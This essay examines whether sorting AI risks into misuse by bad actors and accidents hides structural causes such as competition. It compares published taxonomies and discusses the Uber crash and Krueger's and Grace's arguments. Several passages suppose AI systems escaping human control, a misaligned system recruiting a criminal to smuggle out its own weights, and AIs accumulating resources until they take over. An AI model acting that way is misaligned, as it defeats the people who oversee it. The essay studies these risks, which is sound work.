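# Does the Good Actor Versus Bad Actor Framing Obscure Structural AI Risks?

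## How threat models sort the causes of harm from AI

Much AI policy starts from the question of who might use AI to do harm. A terrorist might ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen, a gang might automate fraud, or a hostile state might steal a model and use it against its rivals. The good-versus-bad-actor framing ("the actor framing" for short) generalises from such cases. It explains AI risk by who holds the technology and what they intend, so that safety means helping responsible actors and stopping malicious ones. Critics answer that competition, failures inside organisations and everyday use can do great damage without any malicious actor, and that people who look for malicious actors will miss it. The two camps work from different threat models, which are accounts of what could cause harm, by what route, and where someone could stop it.

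Suppose a blackout hits a region where several companies run the electricity grid with the help of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. An investigation might find that an attacker used an AI model to break into a control room. It might instead find that there was no intruder, and that an agent had no record that a transmission line needed maintenance, sent too much current down it and burned it out. An investigation that looked back ten years might find that every company in the market had stopped paying engineers to check the agents' decisions, because any company that kept its engineers lost contracts to cheaper rivals.

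Each finding calls for a different remedy. If the problem was the attacker, the remedy is to keep powerful models and control rooms out of such people's reach. If it was the missing record, the company needs better data and more testing. The price war is harder to fix, because a company that rehires its engineers when its competitors don't may go out of business and leave the region no safer. Fixing it would take a rule that binds all the companies at once. All three investigators could also be right, since the attacker may have got in because nobody was checking any more. Choosing a threat model means choosing which cause in such a chain to address, so an argument about categories is usually also an argument about what to do.

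### The basic terms

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, as the attacker did. An accident is unintended harm caused by a failure in a system or in the organisation that runs it. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not want. The blackout would be a case of misalignment if training had rewarded the agent for keeping the power flowing but never for checking the lines, so that it skipped the checks whenever it could.

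A structural cause, such as the price war among the grid companies, is an incentive or other feature of the situation that pushes even competent, well-meaning actors towards harmful choices. A structural risk is one that would remain much the same if any single actor behaved differently.

Terms such as "accident" and "structural" assign blame as well as describe events, which is one reason people disagree about them. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents but still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

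### Three published schemes

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts catastrophes by four kinds of cause, one of which is bad human intent. Malicious use has an intentional cause. The AI race has an environmental or structural cause, because competition drives companies and states to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in no one's interest. Organisational risks are accidental, and the paper's precedents for them (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger space shuttle) were institutional failures as much as technical ones. Rogue AIs, systems that escape human control, have an internal cause.

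Two years later, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) grouped together risks that similar countermeasures would reduce, and named a driver for each group. The driver is an adversarial user for misuse, an adversarial AI for misalignment, the complexity of the real world for mistakes, and "incentives, culture, etc." for structural risks. The grid agent and its unmaintained line are their own example of a mistake.

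The distinction between misalignment and a mistake depends on whether the AI system knows that it is causing harm, in an unusually wide sense of "knowing". The system counts as knowing if the reason for the bad output lies in the system or its training, where one could in principle find it. If the reason lies in the surroundings, the system has made a mistake, as when it tells a joke about death to a user who turns out to be at a funeral. The burned-out line is therefore a mistake if nobody gave the agent the maintenance record, and misalignment if training taught it to ignore such records. Mistakes differ from structural risks partly in time, because a mistake takes a short run of outputs, while structural harm builds up over a period long enough that people could, in principle, have counteracted it.

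Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas overlap and leave gaps. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. They also leave mistakes and structural risks outside the scope of their paper. The two areas they do cover both involve an adversary, and they write of "bad AI actors" alongside "bad human actors". This is still something like the actor framing, extended to count AI systems as actors.

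The third scheme has the widest official backing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second International AI Safety Report with guidance from more than 100 experts, among them nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They use three categories:

- Malicious use covers criminal activity and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
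- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- Systemic risks are those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The two that the report examines are effects on jobs and on human autonomy, people's ability to form and act on their own beliefs and goals.

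(In European Union law "systemic risk" means something else, a wider class of severe risks from the most capable models.)

Competition is not one of these three categories. Bengio and colleagues discuss it as a market failure, in a chapter on why the risks are hard to manage. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and countries face a similar choice between advancing their own AI and adding safety measures that slow it down. The chapter thus treats competition as an obstacle to managing risks, not as a risk itself. This division is defensible, but an official who used the headings of the risk chapter as a checklist would miss competition. The glossary similarly omits systemic risks from its definition of a safe AI system, which is one that is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction.

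Some harms also don't fit the category they are placed in. The section on manipulation is under malicious use, but it includes people becoming dependent on AI companions (chatbots that simulate a friend or partner), a harm that Bengio and colleagues describe as unintended.

Set side by side, the schemes agree about malice and part company over nearly everything else.

| Source of the harm | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
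|---|---|---|---|
| A person means to do harm | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious use |
| An AI system pursues unwanted ends | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Malfunctions (loss of control) |
| Something fails and nobody meant it to | Organisational risks | Mistakes | Malfunctions (reliability) |
| Competition rewards unsafe choices | AI race | Structural risks | No category; discussed as a market failure |
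| Ordinary use changes society | Partly under AI race (unemployment, dependence) | Structural risks | Systemic risks |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and covers race dynamics, accidents, indifference and collective action problems in a separate chapter. This separation has some merit, because a race between companies does not hurt anybody directly but makes a break-in, a faulty agent or a careless organisation more likely. Listing races next to cyberattacks puts a pressure in the same category as an event.

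### The actor framing as four claims

None of these schemes is a pure case of the actor framing, since all of them make room for harm without malice. The framing is easier to examine as four separate claims:

1. Serious harm from AI starts with bad intent.
2. One can tell good actors from bad ones.
3. AI is safe enough in good hands.
4. Policymakers should therefore deny AI to some actors and strengthen others.

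Few people would sign all four in this bare form, but governments and companies act on versions of each.

The DeepMind paper comes close to the claim about intent. Shah and colleagues think severe harm is much less likely to come from an AI system's mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. They argue that where people already expect attackers, defences strong enough to stop an attacker will also stop a mistake, and that elsewhere ordinary safety engineering can handle most of the rest. This argument depends on counting the AI itself as a possible adversary, not only malicious humans. They find severe mistakes more plausible in military settings, where competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks, so even their case for worrying mainly about adversaries includes a structural cause. The US government's AI Action Plan, in the text annotated by the think tank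 CNAS (2025), also looks beyond adversaries, since it aims to keep malicious actors from misusing or stealing the technology but also calls for watching for unforeseen risks.

Anyone who sells access to a model has a practical need to tell good actors from bad. Shah and colleagues propose restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and approved uses. Many of these capabilities are dual-use, as when the same knowledge of viruses can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. They want to block the weapon-maker while everyone else keeps the benefit. They do not assume that vetting works perfectly, so they add monitoring to catch those who get past it. How accurate the vetting has to be depends on how much damage one missed case could do.

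The boldest official statement about AI in good hands comes from a US Department of War (2026) memorandum on AI strategy. It told senior leaders and commanders that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI pursues the ends people intend. It also asks for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and sets up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The department concedes that alignment is imperfect but judges this less dangerous than falling behind an adversary. A rival's defence ministry could make the same judgement about its own use of AI. The exception in the DeepMind paper was for this kind of setting.

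The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 combines strengthening allies with denying technology to adversaries. It calls for exporting American AI hardware, models, software, applications and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI ...", as quoted by MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. It also calls for stronger controls on the export of computing power and for stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. The Biden administration had leaned more on denial, relying heavily on chip export controls. In January 2025 it proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power, which drew protests from allies, according to CNAS. Both administrations used access to American technology to influence other countries.

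The case for denying dangerous AI to malicious actors and strengthening responsible ones depends on more than the claim that serious harm starts with bad intent. Even if malice were behind every serious harm, denying access would still go wrong if officials could not recognise the malicious, and strengthening responsible actors would still be a bad idea if careful people regularly lost control of what they were given. Conversely, someone can reject the claim about intent and still want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, because malice can be worth guarding against even if it is not the only source of harm. Showing that the actor framing describes AI risk badly would therefore not refute many of the policies based on it.

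### What "obscures" could mean

The complaint that a popular way of sorting AI risks hides some causes of harm goes back at least to 2019. That year, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, said that dividing all AI risks into accidents and misuse "obscures" how technology creates risk by shaping people's environment and incentives. This criticism covers more than the actor framing, because it applies to engineers who worry about faulty systems as well as officials who worry about criminals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, objected that both groups look for one agent, a wrongdoer or a careless engineer, whose better behaviour would have prevented the harm. Their article does not separate three complaints that need different evidence.

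One claim is that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse will work on too narrow a range of problems. Applied to the actor framing, this is a claim about how officials, researchers and funders spend their time, and it can be checked against agendas, budgets and statutes. A narrow idea does not always lead to narrow work. An agency can have one office for terrorism and another for market competition, and the first need not take resources from the second.

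Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the usual perspectives tend to consider only the last step before the harm. Their best evidence is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Nobody wanted a death, and blaming the vision system was wrong. The case is good evidence that what looks like a technical fault can have a structural cause. It is weaker evidence of a structural risk, because a single company could have prevented the crash by leaving the brake on.

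The remaining complaint is that focusing on the last step before the harm favours ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and the punishment of culpable individuals, when the better remedy may be a regulation or an agreement that changes everyone's incentives together. A mistaken view of causes makes a poor remedy more likely but doesn't guarantee one. A government that wrongly blames every blackout on sabotage will lock its control rooms, which is worth doing anyway. Nor does a correct view guarantee a good remedy. A minister who understands the price war among the grid companies may still go after foreign hackers, because she has a law against hacking and no power over the price of electricity.

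## What makes a risk structural

Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that people look only at the last step before a harm, and they offered a way to tell when this is a mistake. The test is to imagine that one agent, such as a wrongdoer or a careless engineer, had behaved better. They assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same, as it would in the price war if only one grid company rehired its engineers. By contrast, people who think in terms of misuse or accidents expect the risk to shrink.

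Social scientists call this the difference between agency and structure. Agency is what individuals decide, and structure is the environment and incentives under which they decide.

### The avalanche

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare a structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set off the avalanche. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) explain in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that many people could set it off, so preventing it would mean stopping all of them.

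Suppose a hundred skiers cross a slope each winter, and each has a 1% chance of starting an avalanche, independently of the others. The chance of at least one avalanche is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping one skier at home leaves it at about 63%, but making the slope gentler, so that each skier's chance falls to 0.5%, lowers it to 39%. Suppose instead that one of the hundred skiers on the original slope is reckless, and ten times as likely as the others to start an avalanche. Banning him lowers the chance from 67% to 63%, which is worth doing but leaves most of the danger. If only two skiers crossed the slope, both careful, keeping one at home would halve the risk.

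So a risk can be more or less structural, depending on how many people could set it off and how alike they are. Competition also adds a pressure that is missing from the skiing example. In the price war, each company that drops its engineers makes it harder for the next one to keep its own, whereas one skier's recklessness gives the others no reason to be reckless.

### Two directions of cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe want analysts to examine how AI and the situation around it affect each other. AI can change the pressures on decision-makers, including competent ones who mean well. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which could become less stable if AI helped states find each other's hidden missiles. They also mention the loss of jobs and privacy, and monopolies that could form if AI favours large companies. None of these harms requires a faulty system or a user who breaks a rule.

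In the other direction, existing pressures affect how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Everyone involved may be well aware of the risk of accidents with such weapons and still go ahead.

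The remedy depends on whether anyone has authority over the competitors. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for every company at once, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the main obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. States have no such authority over them, so they have to agree among themselves, as they did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

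The test is complicated by the fact that a legislature is an agent too. If one vote in parliament could end the price war among the grid companies, then a change in one agent's behaviour would be enough to remove the risk, and the risk would not count as structural. The test makes sense only if the agent is someone who must accept the existing rules. Otherwise the category would exclude every problem that a government could solve, including most of those that Zwetsloot and Dafoe want governments to solve.

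### DeepMind's definition

Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, define structural risks more tightly, as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that would still have happened if one person had acted differently or one system had been better aligned or had stronger safeguards. Most failures to align many AI systems with many people fall under this definition, for example when each system serves its own user well but the users' aims conflict.

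The DeepMind definition is about harms, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 about the level of risk. If the skier who set off Tuesday's avalanche had stayed home, that avalanche would not have happened, but the slope would have been just as dangerous. The avalanche is therefore not a structural harm under the DeepMind definition, although the danger on the slope is a structural risk under the older one. The newer definition also mentions one person and one system but not one company, so a harm that grew out of a whole company's habits might count as structural even though that company could have prevented it.

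Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical strategy for practical reasons, and do not say that these risks matter less. The category is much bigger than the others, each risk often needs its own solution, and an AI developer can do less about these risks because the solutions tend to require new norms or institutions. Shah and colleagues still expect some of their technical work to help, since regulators could make specific demands if there were a method for training models towards any chosen target.

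This division of labour is reasonable for a technical paper, but less reassuring as a plan for dealing with the problem, because the institutions that are supposed to take over may not exist. Besides looking for technical fixes, a frontier developer decides when to release its models and can argue publicly for or against regulation, so it has some influence over the incentives that it and its competitors face.

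### A category or a way of looking

Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure primarily as a perspective one can take on any risk by looking for its structural causes. They think much of the confusion about structural risk comes from treating it as a fixed list. For example, spreading large amounts of machine-written misinformation is misuse, because the people who do it mean to deceive. The misinformation also has a structural cause if researchers released the language model used to write it because their careers reward publication.

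The question of what share of AI risk is structural may therefore have no answer, a little like the question of how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. We can still ask how much the area would grow if the rectangle were a centimetre wider. Clarke and Whittlestone recommend similar questions about risk, such as how important incentives are in causing a given risk, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. They accept that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided theSdefinition acknowledges that the category's borders are vague.

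Clarke later wrote in a comment under the post that the concept now seemed to him mostly a confusing abstraction. He thought the important thing was to remember that bad intent, incompetence and incentives can all make things go wrong, and that often all three are involved.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, goes the other way and builds a larger classification. It has three parts:

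- Antecedent structural causes are pressures that exist before the AI system does its damage, as when a company releases an unsafe model early because of a race.
- Antecedent AI system causes start with the technology, as when the algorithms that choose what people see on social media gradually change their preferences.
- Deleterious feedback loops are cycles in which technology and society keep pushing each other in a harmful direction, as when distrust over autonomous weapons leads states to build more of them.

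Kilian concedes that sorting risks in this way is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since each interaction sets off others. The second group poses a more serious difficulty because it also includes using an AI system to design a biological weapon, the standard example of misuse. If that is structural as well, it is hard to think of an AI risk that isn't. Kilian does say that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and cites Clarke among the researchers who consider most of them inherently structural. This is an odd reading of Clarke, who writes in the cited post that such proportions make no sense.

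A compromise is to describe each risk along several dimensions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from one agent or several, and whether the path to it is linear. A biological weapon attack is intentional, comes from a single agent and follows a linear path. Another risk could be intentional and still involve many agents, so nobody has to choose between calling it misuse or structural. Chin also avoids the term "threat modeling" because it suggests there must be a threat actor.

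In this scheme, however, "structural" describes non-linear paths, where feedback loops or combinations of small failures lead to a large harm. This differs from bad incentives. The grid companies' price war could reduce safety steadily and predictably, while a combination of small faults could bring down a grid even if its owners had every incentive to be careful.

Clarke and Whittlestone's position seems the most workable of these. It accounts for the role of incentives in many kinds of harm without requiring a strict line between structural harms and others. The one-agent test can then help gauge how much the situation explains in a particular case, though the result also depends on which agent one picks.

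### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Clarke and Whittlestone mistakenly call her a passenger. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a longer chain of failures than Zwetsloot and Dafoe could draw on.

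The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency and then, as designed, held off braking for one second in case of a false alarm. By then it could not avoid the collision, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. The human operator was supposed to take over, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

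The NTSB considered several things that might have gone differently.

| Change | Who could have made it | The NTSB's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | The operator | She would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe |
| The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking stays on | Uber | In Volvo's simulations it avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variants and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the rest |
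| The car runs the software that Uber had six months later | Uber | In Uber's simulation the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash |
| A second operator sits in the car | Uber | Removing the second operator had taken away a safeguard |
| Arizona reviews companies' safety plans before they test | The state | Its insufficient oversight contributed to the crash |

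By the DeepMind definition, the woman's death was not a structural harm, because one attentive operator would probably have prevented it. But the level of risk did not depend on this operator alone. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and people tend to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber rarely checked its camera footage, yet in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Had this operator been more careful, another might have been looking at a phone on another night. The risk was therefore structural from an operator's position but not from Uber's, because Uber could have reduced it greatly on its own, and did so after the crash.

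Whether competition pushed Uber into taking the risk is harder to establish. Zwetsloot and Dafoe rely on reports that Uber's engineers felt such pressure. Uber told the NTSB that it held off braking because of false alarms, and that it switched off the Volvo's system because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. A company under investigation has reasons to prefer technical explanations, and Uber's engineers solved both the radar and brake problems after the crash. Haste could plausibly explain why they had not done so before. Uber also said that having one operator per car let it put more cars on the road.

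However, Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews to one person less than five months before the crash, while competitors such as General Motors' Cruise used two. The pressure may have been real, but companies could still choose how to respond to it. The lack of rules is a stronger argument for a structural remedy. Federal safety assessments were voluntary, and Arizona had no process for approving tests. The NTSB recommended making both the assessments and an approval process mandatory for every company that tests such cars.

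### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War to show that technology can do harm without malfunction or misuse. According to one prominent interpretation, popularised by the historian A. J. P. Taylor in *War by Timetable* (1969), the railways helped cause the war. Armies had to mobilise by interlocking train schedules, so governments had to decide quickly and commit everything at once. On 1 August 1914 the German emperor, hoping that France would stay out of the war, asked his chief of staff to send the whole army east against Russia. The general replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men.

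If Germany had refused to back Austria-Hungary in July 1914, there might have been no general war that summer. Whether the underlying risk would have been lower depends on why the war happened. If it came mostly from defensive decisions and uncertainty, the same railway timetables and fears would have made the next crisis just as dangerous. The historian Fritz Fischer argued instead that Germany's leaders sought to expand their power and were willing to risk a war for it. If he was right, a change in one state's aims would have removed much of the danger, and the railways mainly affected how fast events moved.

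Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still disagree about the railways. The timetables alone cannot have caused the war, because Europe had come through crises in 1911 and 1912–13 with much the same rail system and no general war. But the timetables may have shortened the time in which a government could change its mind. The example also shows a limit of the test. Saying what would have happened otherwise requires a theory of why the war broke out, so the result cannot be evidence for that theory.

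### A release that a rival might make anyway

Sometimes the test gives no clear answer even when people agree on the causes. For example, a company may be deciding whether to release an open-weight model that could help criminals. Once the model is public, anyone can strip out its safeguards and the company cannot recall it. Kilian counts the norm of openness among software developers as a structural cause of this risk.

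If a company holds back a model and a rival is going to release an equally capable one in three months, the delay removes only three months of danger. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the delay gives defenders two years to prepare. The company usually can't know which is true when it has to decide, and if it wants to release its model, it has a motive to believe that a rival is close behind. Even if it knew, someone would still have to say how long a delay must be before the risk is no longer "much the same". Holding back might also persuade other companies to do so, in which case one company would have changed the norm.

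### Does the idea cover everything?

If every AI risk has structural causes, critics can fairly reply that the word "structural" no longer distinguishes anything. This is a good objection to Kilian's broad classification. It is a weaker objection to using structure as a perspective, because people can look for structural causes in every risk and still find that they matter more in some than in others. For example, changing the incentives of AI companies might greatly reduce the number of untested releases but do little about a lone poisoner who already has a good enough model. However, the perspective cannot support a claim that structural risks as a group deserve more money than misuse.

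Structural explanations can be tested, even though after any disaster somebody can find a deadline or a competitor and say that it made people careless. If competition forces companies to take a risk, others in the same market should take similar risks or lose ground. Replacing the staff should also make much less difference than a rule that binds every company. Cruise used a second operator, which is weak evidence against the view that the market forced Uber to do without one.

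Predictions about future systems are also testable if they are specific enough. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, adopts DeepMind's four areas of risk. It attributes the structural risks to replacing human operators on a large scale with agents, which act faster than people and often act alike because they have had similar training. It also notes that these risks were still mostly theoretical. If many companies' agents made the same bad decision at once, that would be evidence for the worry, and years of wide use without such episodes would be evidence against it. No such comparison is possible for events like a world war, so structural explanations of them deserve less confidence.

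### Who is responsible

The remaining objection is moral. Blaming the situation seems to excuse everyone in it. Rohin Shah has remarked that "structural" suggests to him that no one was in the wrong. This is a natural way to hear the word, and a company might like people to hear it that way.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young examined this problem, without discussing AI, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy cannot find an affordable flat within reach of her work, and landlords want a deposit of three months' rent. She and her children face homelessness, yet none of the people she deals with has broken a law or treated her badly. Young calls this structural injustice, in which many people pursue their own aims within accepted rules and the combined result puts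 others in danger of deprivation or domination.

Young distinguishes two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, people are responsible for a past harm if their faults caused it, which tends to absolve everyone else. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and carries no blame for having taken part, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, the privileges they get from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others. Young keeps the liability model for cases where someone has done an identifiable wrong.

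On this view, a structural explanation of the Uber crash does not excuse the operator who watched television or the managers who rarely checked on her. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the crash "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable. Companies that tested their cars carefully had done nothing wrong in Tempe, but they still shared responsibility with the regulators for getting better rules. In the price war, the largest grid companies have the most power to press for a common standard, and the residents who would lose electricity have the greatest interest in one.

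The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to the book, objected that Young let people off too lightly, because someone who has a responsibility to act and does nothing year after year eventually deserves blame. Her point applies to AI companies that cite competition as a reason for taking risks. One company may be unable to end a race by slowing down, but it can support a rule that would slow everyone down. If it lobbies against that rule, it can't claim that the race left it no choice.

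## Harms between malice and accident

How much we blame people for a harm usually depends on what they wanted and what they knew. The Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal statutes, makes finer distinctions here than the two categories of "misuse" and "accident". It defines four guilty states of mind, which the plurality in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) ranked from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

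People act with purpose when they consciously desire a result. They act with knowledge when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow, "whatever [their] affirmative desire" (quoted in The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*). Reckless people consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligent people should have been aware of such a risk but were not, as the legal news site SCOTUSblog explains. Blameless accidents fall below all four categories.

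| State of mind | An example with AI |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Someone makes fake sexual images of a colleague to humiliate her |
| Knowledge (a known side effect) | A company powers a data centre with gas, knowing that this will add to carbon emissions |
| Recklessness | A company's tests show that its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice to suicidal users, and it releases the chatbot unchanged to beat a rival |
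| Negligence | A bank lets an AI system reject loan applications and never checks whether it treats ethnic groups differently |
| Blameless accident | A carefully tested driving system fails on a kind of obstacle that nobody could reasonably have foreseen |

The ladder ranks blame, and a less blameworthy act can be more dangerous. Selling a product that is certain to kill 1,000 people means knowing that people will die. Selling one that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million is at most reckless, although its expected death toll is ten times as high. The ladder also describes one person's state of mind at a time. No single rung fits everyone involved in the Uber crash, for example.

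### Krueger's argument

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger thinks that most of the danger from AI lies in the middle of this ladder. He wrote *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* in January 2023 about existential risk ("x-risk"), which includes human extinction. His argument has four premises:

1. Unless regulation stops them, people will deploy any technology that can impose large costs on outsiders without properly accounting for those costs.
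2. Calling the resulting disaster an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable. This absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did.
3. Calling it "misuse" makes it sound like the work of a supervillain, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world.
4. Most people are somewhat selfish, and will accept some risk to the world in return for a large personal benefit.

Krueger concludes that neither word gives a remotely accurate picture of the problem. He accepts each word where it fits, but thinks that dividing AI risk between the two is misleading. In his view, the large majority of existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change.

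To illustrate the selfish trade in the last premise, suppose the founder of an AI company believes that her next system will make her enormously rich but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Some people would accept a 1% chance of dying for that much money, but the founder is also accepting it for about eight billion others, so the expected number of deaths is 80 million. She could make this trade without wishing anyone harm if she considered only the risk to her own life.

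Krueger's argument depends more on its premises about behaviour than on those about words, but he offers little evidence for the premises about behaviour. Even without regulation, companies take some precautions because they fear lawsuits and lost customers. Those fears do little to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no survivors to bring a lawsuit, so his pessimism is more convincing about extinction than about faulty products.

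People's recklessness also doesn't show that the risk is structural. A developer with no competitors could gamble just as recklessly, and putting a more cautious person in charge might remove the danger. Krueger needs the further claim that incentives would push the replacement towards the same gamble. He mentions that developers race each other and that teams find excuses for cutting corners, but how strongly such pressures constrain a particular company is a separate question from whether its managers are reckless.

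### What the critics said

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that outcomes people want are clearly different from outcomes they don't want. In his example, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, kills everyone, and the people who turned it on either wanted this or didn't. Experts may find it too obvious to mention that they are worried about the unwanted outcome, but Byrnes finds that newcomers assume he is talking about villains, however often he corrects them. He sees talking about accidents as a way to move people away from the actor framing.

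Rob Bensinger, another commenter, thought the distinction could also handle mixed cases. In his view, if a would-be dictator builds an AI and loses control of it, the result counts as an accident because the dictator's intentions no longer matter.

Krueger's shortest answer was "A known side-effect is not an accident." He also asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or merely being able to predict it, which is the central question in the dispute. Byrnes counts any harm that nobody wanted as an accident, even if everyone saw it coming, while Krueger takes "accident" to mean a harm that nobody could have foreseen. Much of their disagreement would disappear if Byrnes said "unwanted" and Krueger said "unforeseeable" instead. Krueger suggested that "unintentional" would usually be a better word than "accident".

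Byrnes asked whether Krueger would still object if people replaced "accident" everywhere with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who ran the AGI code did not intend or desire. Krueger said he would, because he thought people would go on reasoning as if nobody could have foreseen the harm. He also objected that the phrase assumes there is such a thing as "the AGI code" and so leaves out many possible risks.

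In the same discussion, Byrnes gave an example that fits neither category. Two countries at war each tell an AGI to win, and the systems obey and together wipe out humanity. Neither system has done anything its designers didn't intend, but Byrnes would not necessarily call either country a bad actor or its behaviour misuse. He agreed that accident versus misuse is "not a good dichotomy for AGI x-risk". He still regards such cases as exceptions, since an AI that seeks power and kills everyone is clearly doing something its designers never wanted. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say that the designers in the war example intended extinction, and that intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications. In this example, the order to win did not specify that humanity should survive.

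The commenters also disagreed about whether "accident" excuses people. Olivier Coutu wrote that road safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Byrnes answered that President Carter's commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island" assigned plenty of blame. Krueger thought Rohin Shah had a good point that calling a harm an "accident" often puts blame on a company, while calling it "structural" excuses the company, and he accepted that there was a rhetorical case against "structural". But he worried that avoiding the word would lead people to think AI developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

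One commenter suggested calling the risk "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would decide that the problem had nothing to do with them. His objection also applies to the legal degrees of fault. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so developers who have convinced themselves that their model is safe are at worst negligent. If regulators considered only what developers knew, they would reward companies for skipping tests that their models might fail.

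### Grace's businessman

Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) describes a disaster that seems to fit several categories at once. She defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, misalignment as one that the AI wanted but its creators did not, and an accident as one that those in power did not want but that happened through error.

In her example, Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy, and his business will struggle unless he does. He suspects that if many people buy such systems, the AIs will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as business owners use petrol vehicles even when they expect climate change to be a catastrophe. The systems gradually accumulate resources and influence, but their only goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. They end up devoting the whole universe to thriving 21st-century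 businesses, and the future is worthless.

The AIs wanted this outcome and Bob did not design them, so it looks like misalignment. But Grace stipulates that people like Bob knowingly chose it over a long and glorious human future in which their businesses did less well, which looks like misuse. The legislators or manufacturers who left the decision to Bob may also have caused it by accident. Grace concludes that outcomes result from several parties' choices, so it may make no sense to trace them to one party's values. She considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

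Her case about sorting disasters into exclusive categories is persuasive, but it uses "wanted" in two senses. Bob wants a package that includes the bad future, but only for the sake of the other part. In legal terms, the bad future is something like a known side effect of his purchase. Even that overstates his role, because his purchase alone makes almost no difference. If he refuses and his competitors buy, the AIs still take over and Bob goes out of business. The ladder is much less helpful when the harm takes a million purchases than when one person's act produces it.

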